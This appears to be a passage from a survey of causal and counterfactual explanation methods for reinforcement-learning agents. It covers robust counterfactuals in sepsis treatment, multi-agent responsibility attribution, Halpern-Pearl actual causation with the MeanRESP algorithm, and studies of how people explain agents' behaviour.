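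They tested the method on hospital records of 15,992 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, doctors had chosen one of 25 combinations of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. With up to three of these choices changed, the total score for organ failure fell by a median of 5%. For 176 patients it fell by at least 15%, and the researchers suggest that experts look at these cases more closely. In one of them, the method recommended giving more fluids early on.

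Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez show that any two models of the type they use give the same counterfactual answers if they fit the same transition probabilities. This removes the ambiguity in the taxi's three models only if we already accept that type of model, and the data can't show that patients' bodies work as it assumes.

### Answers that hold in every causal model

Another approach is to calculate the range of answers across all the causal models that fit, which in the taxi example is 0% to 25%. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) derives formulas for this range, which previously required solving optimisation problems that grew exponentially. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an RL problem.

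Without further assumptions, the range can be too wide to be useful. In one small example from the paper, it runs from 0 to 1, while the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues therefore assume counterfactual stability and monotonicity. Monotonicity means that seeing an outcome occur never makes it less likely under a different action, and that a possible outcome which didn't occur never becomes more likely. These assumptions reduce the range in the small example to a single value, 0.6. They narrow the taxi's range only to between 0.5% and 25%, by excluding the model in which slow taxis crash only when faster ones wouldn't. That model may be the right one if the main danger of driving slowly is a collision from behind. Lally and colleagues also provide formulas that don't use these assumptions, for cases where an expert rejects them.

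They then look for the policy with the best worst case across the whole range. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, this policy's average worst-case reward was 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy based on the Gumbel-max model. The comparison favours their method because it measures what the method maximises. On one failed treatment, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average. The cautious policy also tends to repeat the original actions when it can't guarantee an improvement, so "no change recommended" does not mean that nothing would have helped.

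In practice, researchers also have to estimate the transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) gives each probability a range that depends on the amount of data. It looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have raised the expected reward above a chosen level, whichever probabilities in those ranges and whichever causal model are correct. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated this number.

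In one of their examples, an agent crossing a grid walked into a fire. Changing one action would usually have kept it out of the fire, but it would never have reached its goal. Changing two would have brought it to the goal more than 60% of the time. As with Miller's foils, the explanation depends on the alternative the user has in mind. The researchers describe such a set of changes as a robust version of an actual cause. The only possible causes in their method are the agent's actions, so it would never identify ice as the cause of a crash. Most of their experiments also used ranges estimated from 100,000 simulated episodes, far more than most hospitals could supply.

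### When the event is another agent's decision

For a taxi, a lorry that brakes suddenly is an event much like ice, and a researcher could include it in the chance factor u. This works if the lorry driver braked for a cat. But if the driver braked because the taxi cut in, the lorry would not have braked if the taxi had stayed in its lane. The researcher therefore can't hold the braking fixed, and the model needs a separate equation for the driver's decision.

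In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) build models of this kind for several agents that each see only part of the situation. Each agent acts on its information state, meaning whatever it has observed and remembered that affects its choice. When a researcher changes one agent's action, the others respond according to their own policies.

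Existing definitions of causation run into trouble when one agent responds to another's actions. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Under the but-for test, only the assassin is a cause, because the assassin would have poisoned the water if the bodyguard had protected the wine. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard is also a cause, because other actions can be held fixed as they actually happened. With the poison fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject this result because the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

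In another example, an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have poisoned it a minute later if it had still been clean. Saving the victim would require intervening on both actions, to prevent the first poisoning and to keep the second from happening. The but-for test therefore gives the strange answer that the cause of death was poisoning the water the first time together with not poisoning it the second time.

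Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would all have to change for the outcome to change, and splits that set in two. An action is part of the cause if the agent would still have been in the same information state when it acted, and a background condition otherwise. The bodyguard is not a cause, because changing the assassin's action alone is enough to change the outcome. When the assassin has two chances, only the first poisoning is a cause, because not poisoning the glass the first time would have changed what the assassin saw at the second chance.

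Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome by dividing the number of its actions in the cause by the number of actions in the cause and background conditions together. An assassin who would have tried only once scores 1, but one who was ready to try again scores ½. To avoid rewarding persistence, Triantafyllou and colleagues leave an agent's own background actions out of the count, so both assassins score 1. They also average the score over all the causes of the outcome, counting zero for any cause that includes none of the agent's actions, whereas Chockler and Halpern use only the cause that gives the highest score.

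The researchers compared the definitions on a card game between two teams of two, using games that one team had failed to win. In a typical game with 12 decisions by that team, Halpern and Pearl's definition counted as causes at least two decisions that were background conditions by the researchers' criterion, and the but-for test counted at least three. Correcting these errors changed the players' responsibility scores by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the scoring method. The researchers assumed that they knew every chance factor in each game. They also treated the opposing team as part of the environment, so the opponents could not be responsible for anything. The original program checked every combination of alternative actions, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) replaces this with a tree search.

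*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter test, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a strategy guaranteed to prevent the outcome whatever the others did. The paper describes a driver who braked at a yellow light and was hit by the lorry behind. The bodyguard is also not responsible under this test, since the assassin could respond to either choice. But where chance plays a part, few actions guarantee a particular outcome, so there may be no agent who meets the test.

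### Dividing an effect between agents and surroundings

A decision may affect an outcome through other agents' reactions. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) examine a simulated sepsis patient. An AI system recommends each treatment, and a clinician can overrule it. The treatment failed, but it would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82 if the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10. Part of this effect comes from the patient's response to the different treatment, and part from the different decisions the AI and the clinician would have made afterwards.

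To separate the effect of later decisions from that of the patient's condition, the method uses a hypothetical case in which the patient receives the original treatment at step 10, but the AI and the clinician then act as they would have after the alternative treatment. The probability of success in this case is 0.374, so 45.6% of the effect comes from the later decisions. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the patient's condition. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the effect of the later decisions between the AI and the clinician, with the larger share going to the AI. The researchers suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's reactions should take only 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

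Their other experiment shows a limitation of these shares. A language model directed two robots that collected and delivered objects. When the researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent that robot to a different destination. The method gave the robot all of the agents' share of the effect and the language model none, because only the robot could act on the environment directly. But the new instruction was part of the causal chain, just as picking up the blue key was in the gridworld. The method would never assign a share to a manager that acts only by giving orders.

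How people divide responsibility may affect what agents do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers agents that weigh their travel time against a penalty for being responsible for a collision. Suppose the taxi's penalty for each crash is 150 minutes multiplied by its share of the responsibility. At a crash risk of 2%, full responsibility lowers the short road's score from −8 to −11, and the taxi takes the long road. If the rules always assign half the responsibility to whoever maintains the road, the score is −9.5 and the taxi takes the short road. The rule for dividing responsibility is therefore one of the causes of the taxi's choice.

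## Comparing causes of different kinds in one model

The taxi's choice of road may depend on the ice its sensors report, the weight it gives to safety and the crash risk it expects. Most of the methods described so far test only one kind of cause. RACCER varies the state, reward decomposition compares components of the reward, and action influence models follow an action's effects. Nashed and Goldman treat the calculation that produces an action as a structural causal model, which lets them test several kinds of cause. The model's variables include state features, rewards, transition probabilities (the chance that an action leads to each possible next state) and the values of future states. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) extends the framework and adds faster algorithms.

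### When either of two factors is enough

The framework needs a definition of causation that still works when the but-for test fails. Suppose the crash risk on the short road can be 2% or 2.5%, and the safety weight can be 0.5 or 0.7. The long road always scores −10.

| Score of the short road | Safety weight 0.5 | Safety weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash risk 2% | −8, takes short road | −9.6, takes short road |
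| Crash risk 2.5% | −9, takes short road | −11, takes long road |

The actual risk is 2% and the actual weight is 0.5. Raising either one alone doesn't change the taxi's choice, so both fail the but-for test. But raising both makes the taxi take the long road. The choice is overdetermined, because the low risk and the low weight are each enough to keep the taxi on the short road. Halpern gives the example of a forest that burns down after an arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, where either alone would have started the fire.

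Halpern and Pearl deal with such cases by applying the but-for test in an altered situation. If the safety weight were 0.7, the taxi would still take the short road, but its choice would depend on the crash risk, so the crash risk counts as a cause.

Without some restriction, this test would accept too much. In a situation where Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks only if Billy does, so Billy's throw would count as a cause even though his rock never touched the bottle. The definition therefore has a further condition, (b) below. Write X for the candidate variables, x for their actual values and φ (phi) for the event to explain. X = x is a *weak cause* of φ if:

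1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There are other variables W, values w for them, and alternative values x′ for X, such that:
   - (a) with X set to x′ and W set to w, φ would not have happened
   - (b) with X kept at x, φ would still have happened if any or all of the variables in W were set to w, even with any of the remaining variables held at their actual values.

An *actual cause* is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause. This excludes causes with irrelevant parts, such as "she dropped a cigarette and sneezed" as the cause of a fire.

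For the taxi, let X be the crash risk and W the safety weight, with w = 0.7. Condition (a) holds because the taxi takes the long road when the risk and the weight are both higher. Condition (b) holds because the taxi takes the short road with either weight when the risk is 2%. The crash risk is therefore an actual cause, and by the same reasoning so is the safety weight.

Billy's throw fails condition (b) if the model includes whose rock hits the bottle. Billy's rock didn't hit it, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break even though Billy throws. In a model that includes only who threw, nothing distinguishes the two throws, so both count as causes.

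### Halpern's later definition

In 2015, Halpern simplified the definition by requiring the variables in W to be held at their actual values. Suzy's throw still counts as a cause, because the test can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle.

The result is different for the overdetermined taxi, because the test can no longer raise the safety weight to 0.7 when its actual value was 0.5. The choice changes only if both variables change, so the low risk and the low weight together are the actual cause, and each is part of it. Halpern proves that any part of a cause under this definition is a cause under the two earlier versions, but the reverse isn't true.

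A passenger could misunderstand either answer, since neither conveys that the low risk or the low weight alone would have been enough. "Because the crash risk was low" suggests that a higher risk would have changed the route, while "because the risk and the weight were both low" suggests that the taxi needed both.

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and that the best we can do is show that a definition is useful. Nashed and colleagues support the two earlier versions of the definition but not the 2015 one. The earlier two can disagree with each other. Suppose one man loads a gun that a second man never fires, while a third man shoots a prisoner with his own gun. The original version counts loading the unfired gun as a cause of the prisoner's death, but the updated version, given above, does not.

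### One graph for features and another for planning

Nashed and colleagues use two causal graphs. In the first, the state features determine the state, and the state determines the action through a fixed policy. The rewards and transition probabilities belong to the *context*, the variables that the modeller holds fixed and doesn't consider as causes. This graph can represent any policy, including a bad one.

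The second graph holds the current state fixed and allows the rewards, transition probabilities and values to vary. Its equations are those of value iteration, a planning method that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = the largest value, over actions a, of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summed over next states s′

T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step and V(s′) is the value of s′. The agent takes the action with the largest sum. The arrows follow the order of the calculation, from the values of distant states to those of nearer ones and finally to the action. The agent can complete this calculation before it moves.

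Changing a reward in this graph recalculates the whole plan. This avoids the error of adding up old reward components with new weights, which MacGlashan and colleagues warned about.

Nashed and colleagues could have combined the two graphs, but argue that doing so would take more computation without allowing new kinds of inference. Yet keeping the graphs separate can make an overdetermined choice appear to have no cause. In the taxi example, both the crash risk and the weight belong to the second graph. If the taxi instead read the crash risk from a road sign, the risk would be a state feature and belong to the first graph, where the weight is fixed at 0.5. The second graph would hold the sign fixed at 2%. Using either graph alone, we would then find no cause, although the taxi would still change roads if both numbers were higher.

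### Scoring the causes

A definition that accepts many causes also needs a way to rank them. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, point out that each person who votes for the winner of an election is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Their score is

responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + the number of other variables that have to change)

In a 6–5 election, each winning vote is decisive, so its score is 1. In an 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote became decisive, so its score is ⅙.

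MeanRESP, the main algorithm of Nashed and colleagues, also takes into account how many alternative values would change the action. For each set of candidate variables X, it works as follows:

1. Start with no other variables changed, so the size of W is 0.
2. Go through every choice of W of that size and every setting of its variables.
3. Reject a setting if applying any part of it, with X at its actual value, already changes the action. This checks condition (b).
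4. For each remaining setting, try all the alternative values of X and record the share of X's possible values that change the action. This checks condition (a).
5. Average these shares over all the settings, counting rejected ones as zero, and divide by 1 + the size of W.
6. If the result is above zero, record X as a weak cause with that score. Otherwise, increase the size of W by one and repeat.

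In the overdetermined taxi example, X is the crash risk. With nothing else changed, a risk of 2.5% leaves the taxi on the short road, so the first round gives zero. In the second round, W is the safety weight. At a weight of 0.5, neither possible risk changes the action, so the share is 0. At 0.7, one of the two does, so the share is ½. The average is ¼, and dividing by 2 gives a score of 0.125. The safety weight gets the same score. Chockler and Halpern's formula would give each of them ½, because it doesn't depend on how many values make a difference.

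Nashed and colleagues show that MeanRESP's expected score for a single variable is the Shapley value if MeanRESP samples settings instead of trying them all and doesn't divide by 1 + the size of W. The division gives less weight to situations that differ more from the actual one.

### A robot with four goals

Nashed and Goldman demonstrate the framework on a robot in a small grid with four goals, several hazards and places where it can repair itself. The robot's state consists of its location, the type of location (normal, repair or hazardous) and the time left before it breaks down. The robot loses 1 point for most moves.

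In the simplest scenario, the robot repairs itself because it is at a repair location, and this cause has a score of 0.64. In another, the robot is two steps from breaking down and turns left. The time to failure gets the highest score, 0.85, because the robot would break down if it went straight to goal 2.

The other scenarios include several versions of a left turn from the same square. In each version in the table, goals 1 to 4 are worth 80, −50, −40 and 100 points.

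| Variables tested | Reward for a repair | Causes of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| State features | 2 | Location (0.60), type of location (0.50) |
| Rewards | −1 | Reward at goal 3 (0.55), reward at goal 1 (0.30) |
| Rewards | 2 | Reward at goal 3 (0.55) |
| Transition probabilities | −1 | Where a right turn leads (0.66), where a left turn leads (0.56) |

The second and fourth rows describe the same decision, but their lists have nothing in common because one analysis held the probabilities fixed and the other held the rewards fixed. Both can be correct, since a different reward or a different probability could each have changed the turn. The higher score for the probabilities doesn't show that they mattered more, because 0.66 is a share of the range from 0 to 1, while 0.55 is a share of the range from −100 to 100 that the researchers allowed for rewards.

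The limits on the rewards also explain why the reward at goal 4 is not among the causes. It was already 100, the highest value allowed. A right turn had only a 1% chance of taking the robot toward this goal, but if rewards could reach 20,000, that chance would be worth 200 points and the reward would be a cause too.

In the third row, the robot earns 2 points for each repair instead of losing 1, so it plans to repair itself over and over. The reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause because the robot will never go there. Nashed and Goldman present this as an example of their method exposing a badly specified objective, but it does so only for a developer who notices that goal 1 is missing from the list of causes, since the repair reward isn't on the list.

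By the Halpern-Pearl definition, the repair reward should be listed as a cause. When repairs lose the robot a point, a low enough reward at goal 1 would stop it from turning left. When repairs earn it 2 points, no reward at goal 1 would. If the reward at goal 1 were that low, the repair reward would therefore decide whether the robot turned left, just as the crash risk decides the taxi's choice at a weight of 0.7. Its absence suggests that either the repair reward was held fixed or the analysis covered only but-for causes.

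In a separate scenario, goals 1 and 2 are both worth 80 points, so it doesn't matter which one a left turn leads to. The only cause is the probability p that a right turn will take the robot toward goal 4, worth 100, rather than goal 3, worth 70. Ignoring the penalty for each move, turning right is worth 70 + 30p. This is more than 80 when p is above ⅓, which covers two-thirds of the possible values and fits the reported score of 0.66.

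For future values, Nashed and colleagues measure how much each future state contributes to the expected value of the current one, and keep the largest contributions at each step. They don't apply the framework's causal definition here because setting a state's value by hand would contradict the equation that calculates it from later states. For the left turn in the second row of the table, this method picks out paths to goal 1, although the robot is more likely to reach goal 2, because a 40% chance of 80 points at goal 1 adds 32 to the expected value, while a 60% chance of −50 at goal 2 subtracts 30. These figures describe what makes up the expected value, but a researcher would still have to change something to find out whether the turn depended on it.

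### How the modeller's choices decide the causes

The effect of the allowed range is easiest to see when only one variable can change. At a safety weight of 0.5, the taxi takes the long road if the crash risk is 3% or more. Suppose only the crash risk varies, from 0 up to some maximum, with all values weighted equally.

| Highest crash risk allowed | Is the 2% risk a cause? | Score |
|---|---|---|
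| 2.5% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | 0.40 |
| 10% | Yes | 0.70 |
| 100% | Yes | 0.97 |

The taxi, the roads and the decision are the same in every row. A modeller can make the crash risk look irrelevant to the decision or almost wholly responsible for it by choosing the range. The modeller therefore needs to justify the range, for example by using the lowest and highest risks recorded on that road in past winters. The 3% threshold doesn't depend on the range, so it is more useful to a passenger than the score.

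Whether a variable counts as a cause also depends on which other variables may change. With a maximum risk of 2.5%, the risk is not a cause if the safety weight is fixed at 0.5, but it becomes one if the weight can rise to 0.7.

Even adding an option that no one chooses can create causes. In an example Halpern discusses, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, and the two opposing votes are not causes of the victory. If a third candidate stands and gets no votes, the two earlier definitions count those two opposing votes as causes. If eight of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, one opposing voter doing the same would have produced a 9–9 tie between the winner and the third candidate. The 2015 definition avoids this result because those eight supporters didn't actually switch.

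The 2015 definition still depends on which variables the model includes. In the forest fire, the match and the lightning are each part of the cause. If we add a variable for whether the match alone started the fire, the lightning becomes the only cause. Halpern defends this result by arguing that adding the variable shows we care whether the lightning was involved. The result is harder to defend in another example, where an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right one and the tracks later rejoin. With one variable for the train's track, flipping the switch doesn't cause the train to arrive. With separate variables for "on the left track" and "on the right track", it does, because the test can leave the switch unflipped and still hold the train off the left track. The train is then on neither track and doesn't arrive. Halpern suggests excluding such abnormal situations.

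Modellers also decide which variables change together. Nashed and colleagues recommend using one variable for how slippery the whole grid is rather than one for each square, because this greatly reduces the computation. But it also alters which changes are being tested. If the taxi's two roads were equally icy, raising the crash risk on only the short road could change the taxi's choice, but raising it equally on both could not.

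MeanRESP has several versions. One averages over every size of W instead of stopping at the smallest that works, and another doesn't divide by the number of values X can take. Nashed and colleagues find no clear reason in principle to prefer any of them.

*Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that identifies and ranks the causes of a decision without assuming a particular causal graph. It does this by sampling alternative worlds from a model that predicts how the environment will develop. Sampling by predicted likelihood is less arbitrary than picking a range by hand, but it makes the ranking depend on the quality of the predictions.

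### Exactness and cost

The Halpern-Pearl definition, as used here, assumes that no variable affects itself through a loop, but planning without a time limit creates such loops. The robot can leave a square and return to it, so each square's value depends on its neighbours' values, which in turn depend on that square's value. With a fixed number of steps, treating the same square at different steps as separate states removes the loops. Nashed and colleagues prove that, for such finite-horizon problems, the resulting graph preserves the causal relationships in the calculation. The analysis is still exact only for the rewards and probabilities tested, because it has to replace each continuous range with a list of values. The graph for state features has no loops, so it gives exact results for any task with discrete states.

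For tasks without a time limit, the method considers only states within a chosen number of steps and removes the arrows that create loops. If that number is too small, the model could miss the reason for a decision. For example, the robot that repairs itself forever needs 40 repairs to earn as much as it would at goal 1, so a model that counted only the next ten steps would not show why endless repairs are attractive.

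Exact calculation is also slow. Ten features with ten values each have 10 billion combinations, and the algorithm must consider 1,024 sets of features. MeanRESP can instead test a random sample. *Estimating Causal Responsibility for Explaining Autonomous Behavior*, by Mahmud, Nashed and colleagues, also studies this approach. Sampling never labels something a cause that isn't one under the definition, but it can miss causes. The probability of missing a cause with score ρ (rho) after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ. For a score of 0.3, this is under 3% after 10 samples. For a score of 0.01, it could be as high as 37% after 100, so an empty list doesn't rule out a weak cause.

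### From a planner to a trained network

MeanRESP can test state features on a trained network because it only has to run the policy on altered states. Nashed and colleagues compared its results with Shapley values in four environments, including Lunar Lander and a highway simulation, using policies from both planning and RL. The sets of top-ranked features differed by about 10–20% on average between methods, even though some of the tasks were simple. A user who sees only the top few causes might therefore get a different explanation from each method.

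Nashed and colleagues write that questions about rewards and transition probabilities aren't possible for a policy network, because its model of the world isn't available in a form that people can interpret. They add that the calculation could technically be run but is unlikely to produce anything a user could understand.

A developer could still apply the second graph to the task on which the network trained. For the taxi with a fixed network, the graph would show that the choice depends on the safety weight, although changing that weight when the taxi is at the junction has no effect. The graph describes an ideal planner with the designer's rewards, so at best it predicts what a retrained taxi would do if training found the best policy. In CoinRun, such a planner would head for the coin wherever it was, so the graph would list the reward for the coin as a cause of a route that the trained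 agent generally didn't take.

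## Which causes people name and prefer

A formal model can produce a long list of causes for one turn of the taxi, but a passenger will probably want only one or two. Psychologists have studied which causes people choose when they explain each other's behaviour, and other researchers have since asked people to explain what machines do. The results seem to conflict on whether people prefer explanations that cite an agent's goal or the situation it faced.

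### Seven categories and thirteen rules

Dazeley and colleagues based the Causal XRL Framework on a model of everyday explanation from Böhm and Pfister's (2015) *How people explain their own and others' behavior*. According to this model, people first decide what kind of behaviour they are explaining, then look for the kinds of cause they associate with it. The same seven categories cover both the behaviour and its causes.

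| Category | Example | Where people look for its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Matthew carries an old lady's bag home | Goals |
| Goal | He wants to help her | Higher goals, temporary states |
| Temporary state | He feels sorry for her | Dispositions, stimulus attributes, events |
| Disposition | He is a helpful person | Nowhere |
| Stimulus attribute (a feature of the person or thing involved) | Her bag is heavy | Nowhere |
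| Outcome | He passes an exam | Actions, temporary states, dispositions, stimulus attributes, events |
| Event | His basement floods | Dispositions, earlier events |

The last column contains 13 rules, such as "goals cause actions" and "temporary states cause goals". People can chain these rules together. For example, Matthew is helpful, so he felt sorry for the lady, so he wanted to help, so he carried her bag. Dispositions and stimulus attributes have no causes in the model because people tend to be satisfied with explanations that stop there. Böhm and Pfister describe what people believe about causes, and they accept that these beliefs could be completely wrong as a scientific theory.

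In a test of the model, 50 psychology students explained 20 short descriptions of behaviour, giving one explanation for each. At least two of three raters agreed on a category for 91% of the explanations. Most results fit the rules. For example, about half the explanations of events cited earlier events. Contrary to the rules, students often explained outcomes by earlier outcomes, such as saying that someone got a job because of good grades.

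The results for actions are less clear. Of the 184 classified explanations of actions, 60 cited a temporary state, 38 a disposition, 34 a stimulus attribute and 28 a goal. Böhm and Pfister nevertheless write that the students mainly explained actions by goals. They base this on a statistical plot that shows which pairings are distinctive. Goals are distinctive of actions because 28 of the 39 goals mentioned in the whole experiment explained actions. The model can accommodate these counts, since states and dispositions also lead to actions, by way of goals.

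In a second experiment, 22 students had ten seconds to think of a particular kind of cause for a behaviour. They produced an average of 0.64 explanations out of a possible 3 when the model contained no path from that kind of cause to the behaviour, and more than 2 when it did. They produced slightly more explanations from causes three steps away (2.38) than from direct causes (2.05), although Böhm and Pfister had expected direct causes to come to mind most easily.

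The researchers suggest that a direct cause, such as the goal of an action, may seem too obvious to mention. This could explain why the students in the first experiment, who had only one explanation to give, often did not mention the goal. The suggestion is less convincing for the second experiment, in which the researchers told the students what kind of cause to give.

### Reasons and the history behind them

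Knobe and Malle, in *Self and Other in the Explanation of Behavior*, distinguish between a person's reasons and the causal history of those reasons. Reasons are the beliefs, desires and values in light of which a person decides to act. If Jessie punished her son "because she thought that he broke the window", that thought was her reason, since she could have reasoned from the broken window to the punishment. "Because she is a tyrant" may also be true, but her tyrannical personality is part of the causal history of her reason, since she would not have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son."

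A causal history can also lie outside the person. Someone might clean a desk because her parents always made her keep things organised, because she is compulsively neat, or because she thinks a clean desk will help her study, but only the last of these is a reason.

This distinction affects how we should read the 28 goals in Böhm and Pfister's experiment. Their model treats desires as goals but both beliefs and moods as temporary states, so some of the 60 temporary states may have been reasons too.

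Knobe and Malle argue that people cite reasons more often for their own actions than for other people's, because they usually know their own reasons and may not know anyone else's. Böhm and Pfister's results are consistent with this. Half of their students imagined performing the behaviour themselves, and half imagined watching someone else do it. The first group cited goals 26 times and dispositions 47 times, while the second cited goals 13 times and dispositions 99 times.

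A passenger in a driverless taxi is an observer. The message "I took the short road because it was faster" is phrased as a reason, which suits a taxi that compares scores at the junction. A taxi with a fixed network may, unlike Jessie, have no reasons, and its designer's safety weight is more like Jessie's personality, which is part of the history behind her choice.

### Explaining agents in games

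People seem to use something like the but-for test when they judge causes. In *Without his cookies, he's just a monster*, Brockbank, Yang and colleagues showed 150 people two simulated farmers who planned routes through a grid to collect berries. Some trees held an unknown number of berries. The optimistic farmer expected eight on each of these trees, and the pessimistic one expected two. A harvest succeeded if the farmer collected at least 20 berries within ten steps.

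One group judged whether each result would have been different if the farmer had started in the opposite corner, and another judged how much the starting place had caused the result. Across 20 harvests, the two sets of judgments correlated at 0.79. The correlation was 0.61 for judgments about the farmer's optimism or pessimism. The lower correlation suggests that people find it harder to imagine a different character than a different starting place, or that they rely on other cues when they judge character. Simple cues, such as whether there were valuable trees near the start, predicted the causal judgments better overall, but imagined alternatives fit the judgments of most individual participants better.

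*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports a study in which 30 people explained agents' behaviour in their own words, whereas the previous participants chose between causes that the researchers had given them. The 30 people first watched agents play StarCraft II. Ten saw only the game, ten also read explanations based on states and actions, and ten read causal explanations from an action influence model. Everyone then watched new behaviour, predicted the agent's next action and explained the behaviour. Each person did this eight times, producing 240 explanations in total.

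The researchers marked every concept in these explanations. Actions and features of the game were the most frequent, followed by references to time, mostly to future steps. Short-term objectives and the agent's overall goals were also common. Many explanations contained several concepts. For example, one participant thought the agent would train marines right away so that it would soon have an army and could attack, which combines an action, a future step and an objective. Even participants who had read no explanations beforehand described causal relationships.

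The order of these concepts is not a ranking of causes. An action may appear in an explanation only because the participant is explaining it. Future steps may have been common because participants had just predicted what the agent would do next. Those who had read causal explanations may have mentioned the agent's goal because the examples they saw ended with it. The study does show that people readily combine the agent's situation with its goal, so a method that can cite only one of them leaves out something people often mention.

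### Purpose in explanations of driving

The most detailed evidence on purpose comes from Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made animations of 14 driving situations. In one, a car turns right at a corner where a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians. Each of 54 people watched seven of the animations, learned where the car was going and responded to four prompts:

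- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions rather than others to reach its goal
- explain how it was influenced to take them
- describe changes to the situation that would make it act differently.

The second prompt was meant to produce explanations by purpose, the third explanations by mechanism and the fourth counterfactual explanations. A separate group of 382 people then rated the 986 usable responses to these three prompts. Each person watched one animation without learning the car's destination and rated 13 explanations of it. The researchers averaged the ratings for detail, completeness and satisfaction into a single quality score.

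Explanations by purpose and by mechanism scored about equally well, and both scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones. The researchers also asked how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions. The answers were the best predictor of both quality and trust, ahead of how much the explanation mentioned other road users, the road layout or traffic laws. This was true whichever prompt had produced the explanation.

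The researchers chose the prompts, so comparing them is a fair test of asking for one kind of explanation rather than another. Purpose had no advantage over mechanism in that test. The stronger result for purpose is a correlation between two ratings by the same people. Someone who liked an explanation might have rated it highly on everything, including how well it covered the car's goals.

Raters judged that 73% of the explanations combined at least two of the three kinds. Even among responses to prompts for a description only, 38% contained phrases that suggest a purpose, for example that the car waited to let people cross.

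The low scores for counterfactual explanations may be due to the prompt, which asked for changes to the situation. A typical answer would be that the car would not have stopped if there had been no pedestrians. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a different counterfactual, "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians", conveys the purpose of stopping. Some counterfactual explanations can therefore satisfy a preference for purposes.

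Half of the people who wrote explanations read that the vehicle was a self-driving car, and the rest read only that it was a car. The wording did not significantly change how good raters found the explanations or how much purpose they saw in them. The researchers conclude that people are as willing to attribute goals to autonomous vehicles as to human drivers. But the questions about detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust described the vehicle to every rater as a self-driving car, so the study did not test whether people want different explanations for human drivers.

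The study also couldn't test whether the explanations were true. The cars appeared in animations that the researchers had designed, so they had no trained policy whose goal they could change to see if the car would still stop.

### Inferring goals while an agent is learning

Observers may attribute goals and plans even to an agent that has barely begun to learn. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first interviewed nine people as they watched an agent learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. Their comments fell into four main themes: how the agent made decisions (50 comments), its knowledge (36), its goals (23) and how it learned (18).

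In the first study, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged people to describe it as if it were human. In a second study, they therefore replaced the human-like character with a cleaning robot and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. They showed 34 people videos from the early, middle and late stages of each robot's training and collected 816 responses. The four themes appeared again, partly because the questionnaire asked about each of them. The change in answers across the stages is more informative. People often said of the early videos that a robot lacked knowledge or was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such comments had almost disappeared by the last videos.

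Some of the inferences went beyond the agent's design. In the interviews, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function did not include safety. In the second study, a participant suggested that the cleaning robot made decisions by calculating the right path to the dirt, but it chose its moves from a table of Q-values without working out a path. Hilpert and colleagues warn that a person teaching a robot might give it unhelpful feedback because of such mistakes.

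People may prefer an explanation because it confirms a mistaken inference they have already made. Someone who believes that the agent values safety will probably find "it went around the hole to stay safe" satisfying, whether or not anything in the agent corresponds to safety.

### A preference for features

Nashed and colleagues tested preferences among kinds of cause more directly, using computer-generated explanations. They showed 189 people from the United States and Canada three clips of a simulated car changing speed or lane on a highway. After each clip, participants ranked seven explanations by how well they would help someone understand the car's behaviour. Four came from the researchers' own causal framework, one each for state features, rewards, transition probabilities and future values, and three came from earlier methods. All seven used the same template, in which the car did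 something "because" of one or more factors.

| Place | What the explanation cited | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (tied) | State features | Causal framework |
| 1 (tied) | Future values | Causal framework |
| 3 | State features | Earlier method |
| 4 (tied) | Rewards | Causal framework |
| 4 (tied) | Transition probabilities | Causal framework |
| 6 | Rewards | Earlier method |
| 7 | Transition probabilities | Earlier method |

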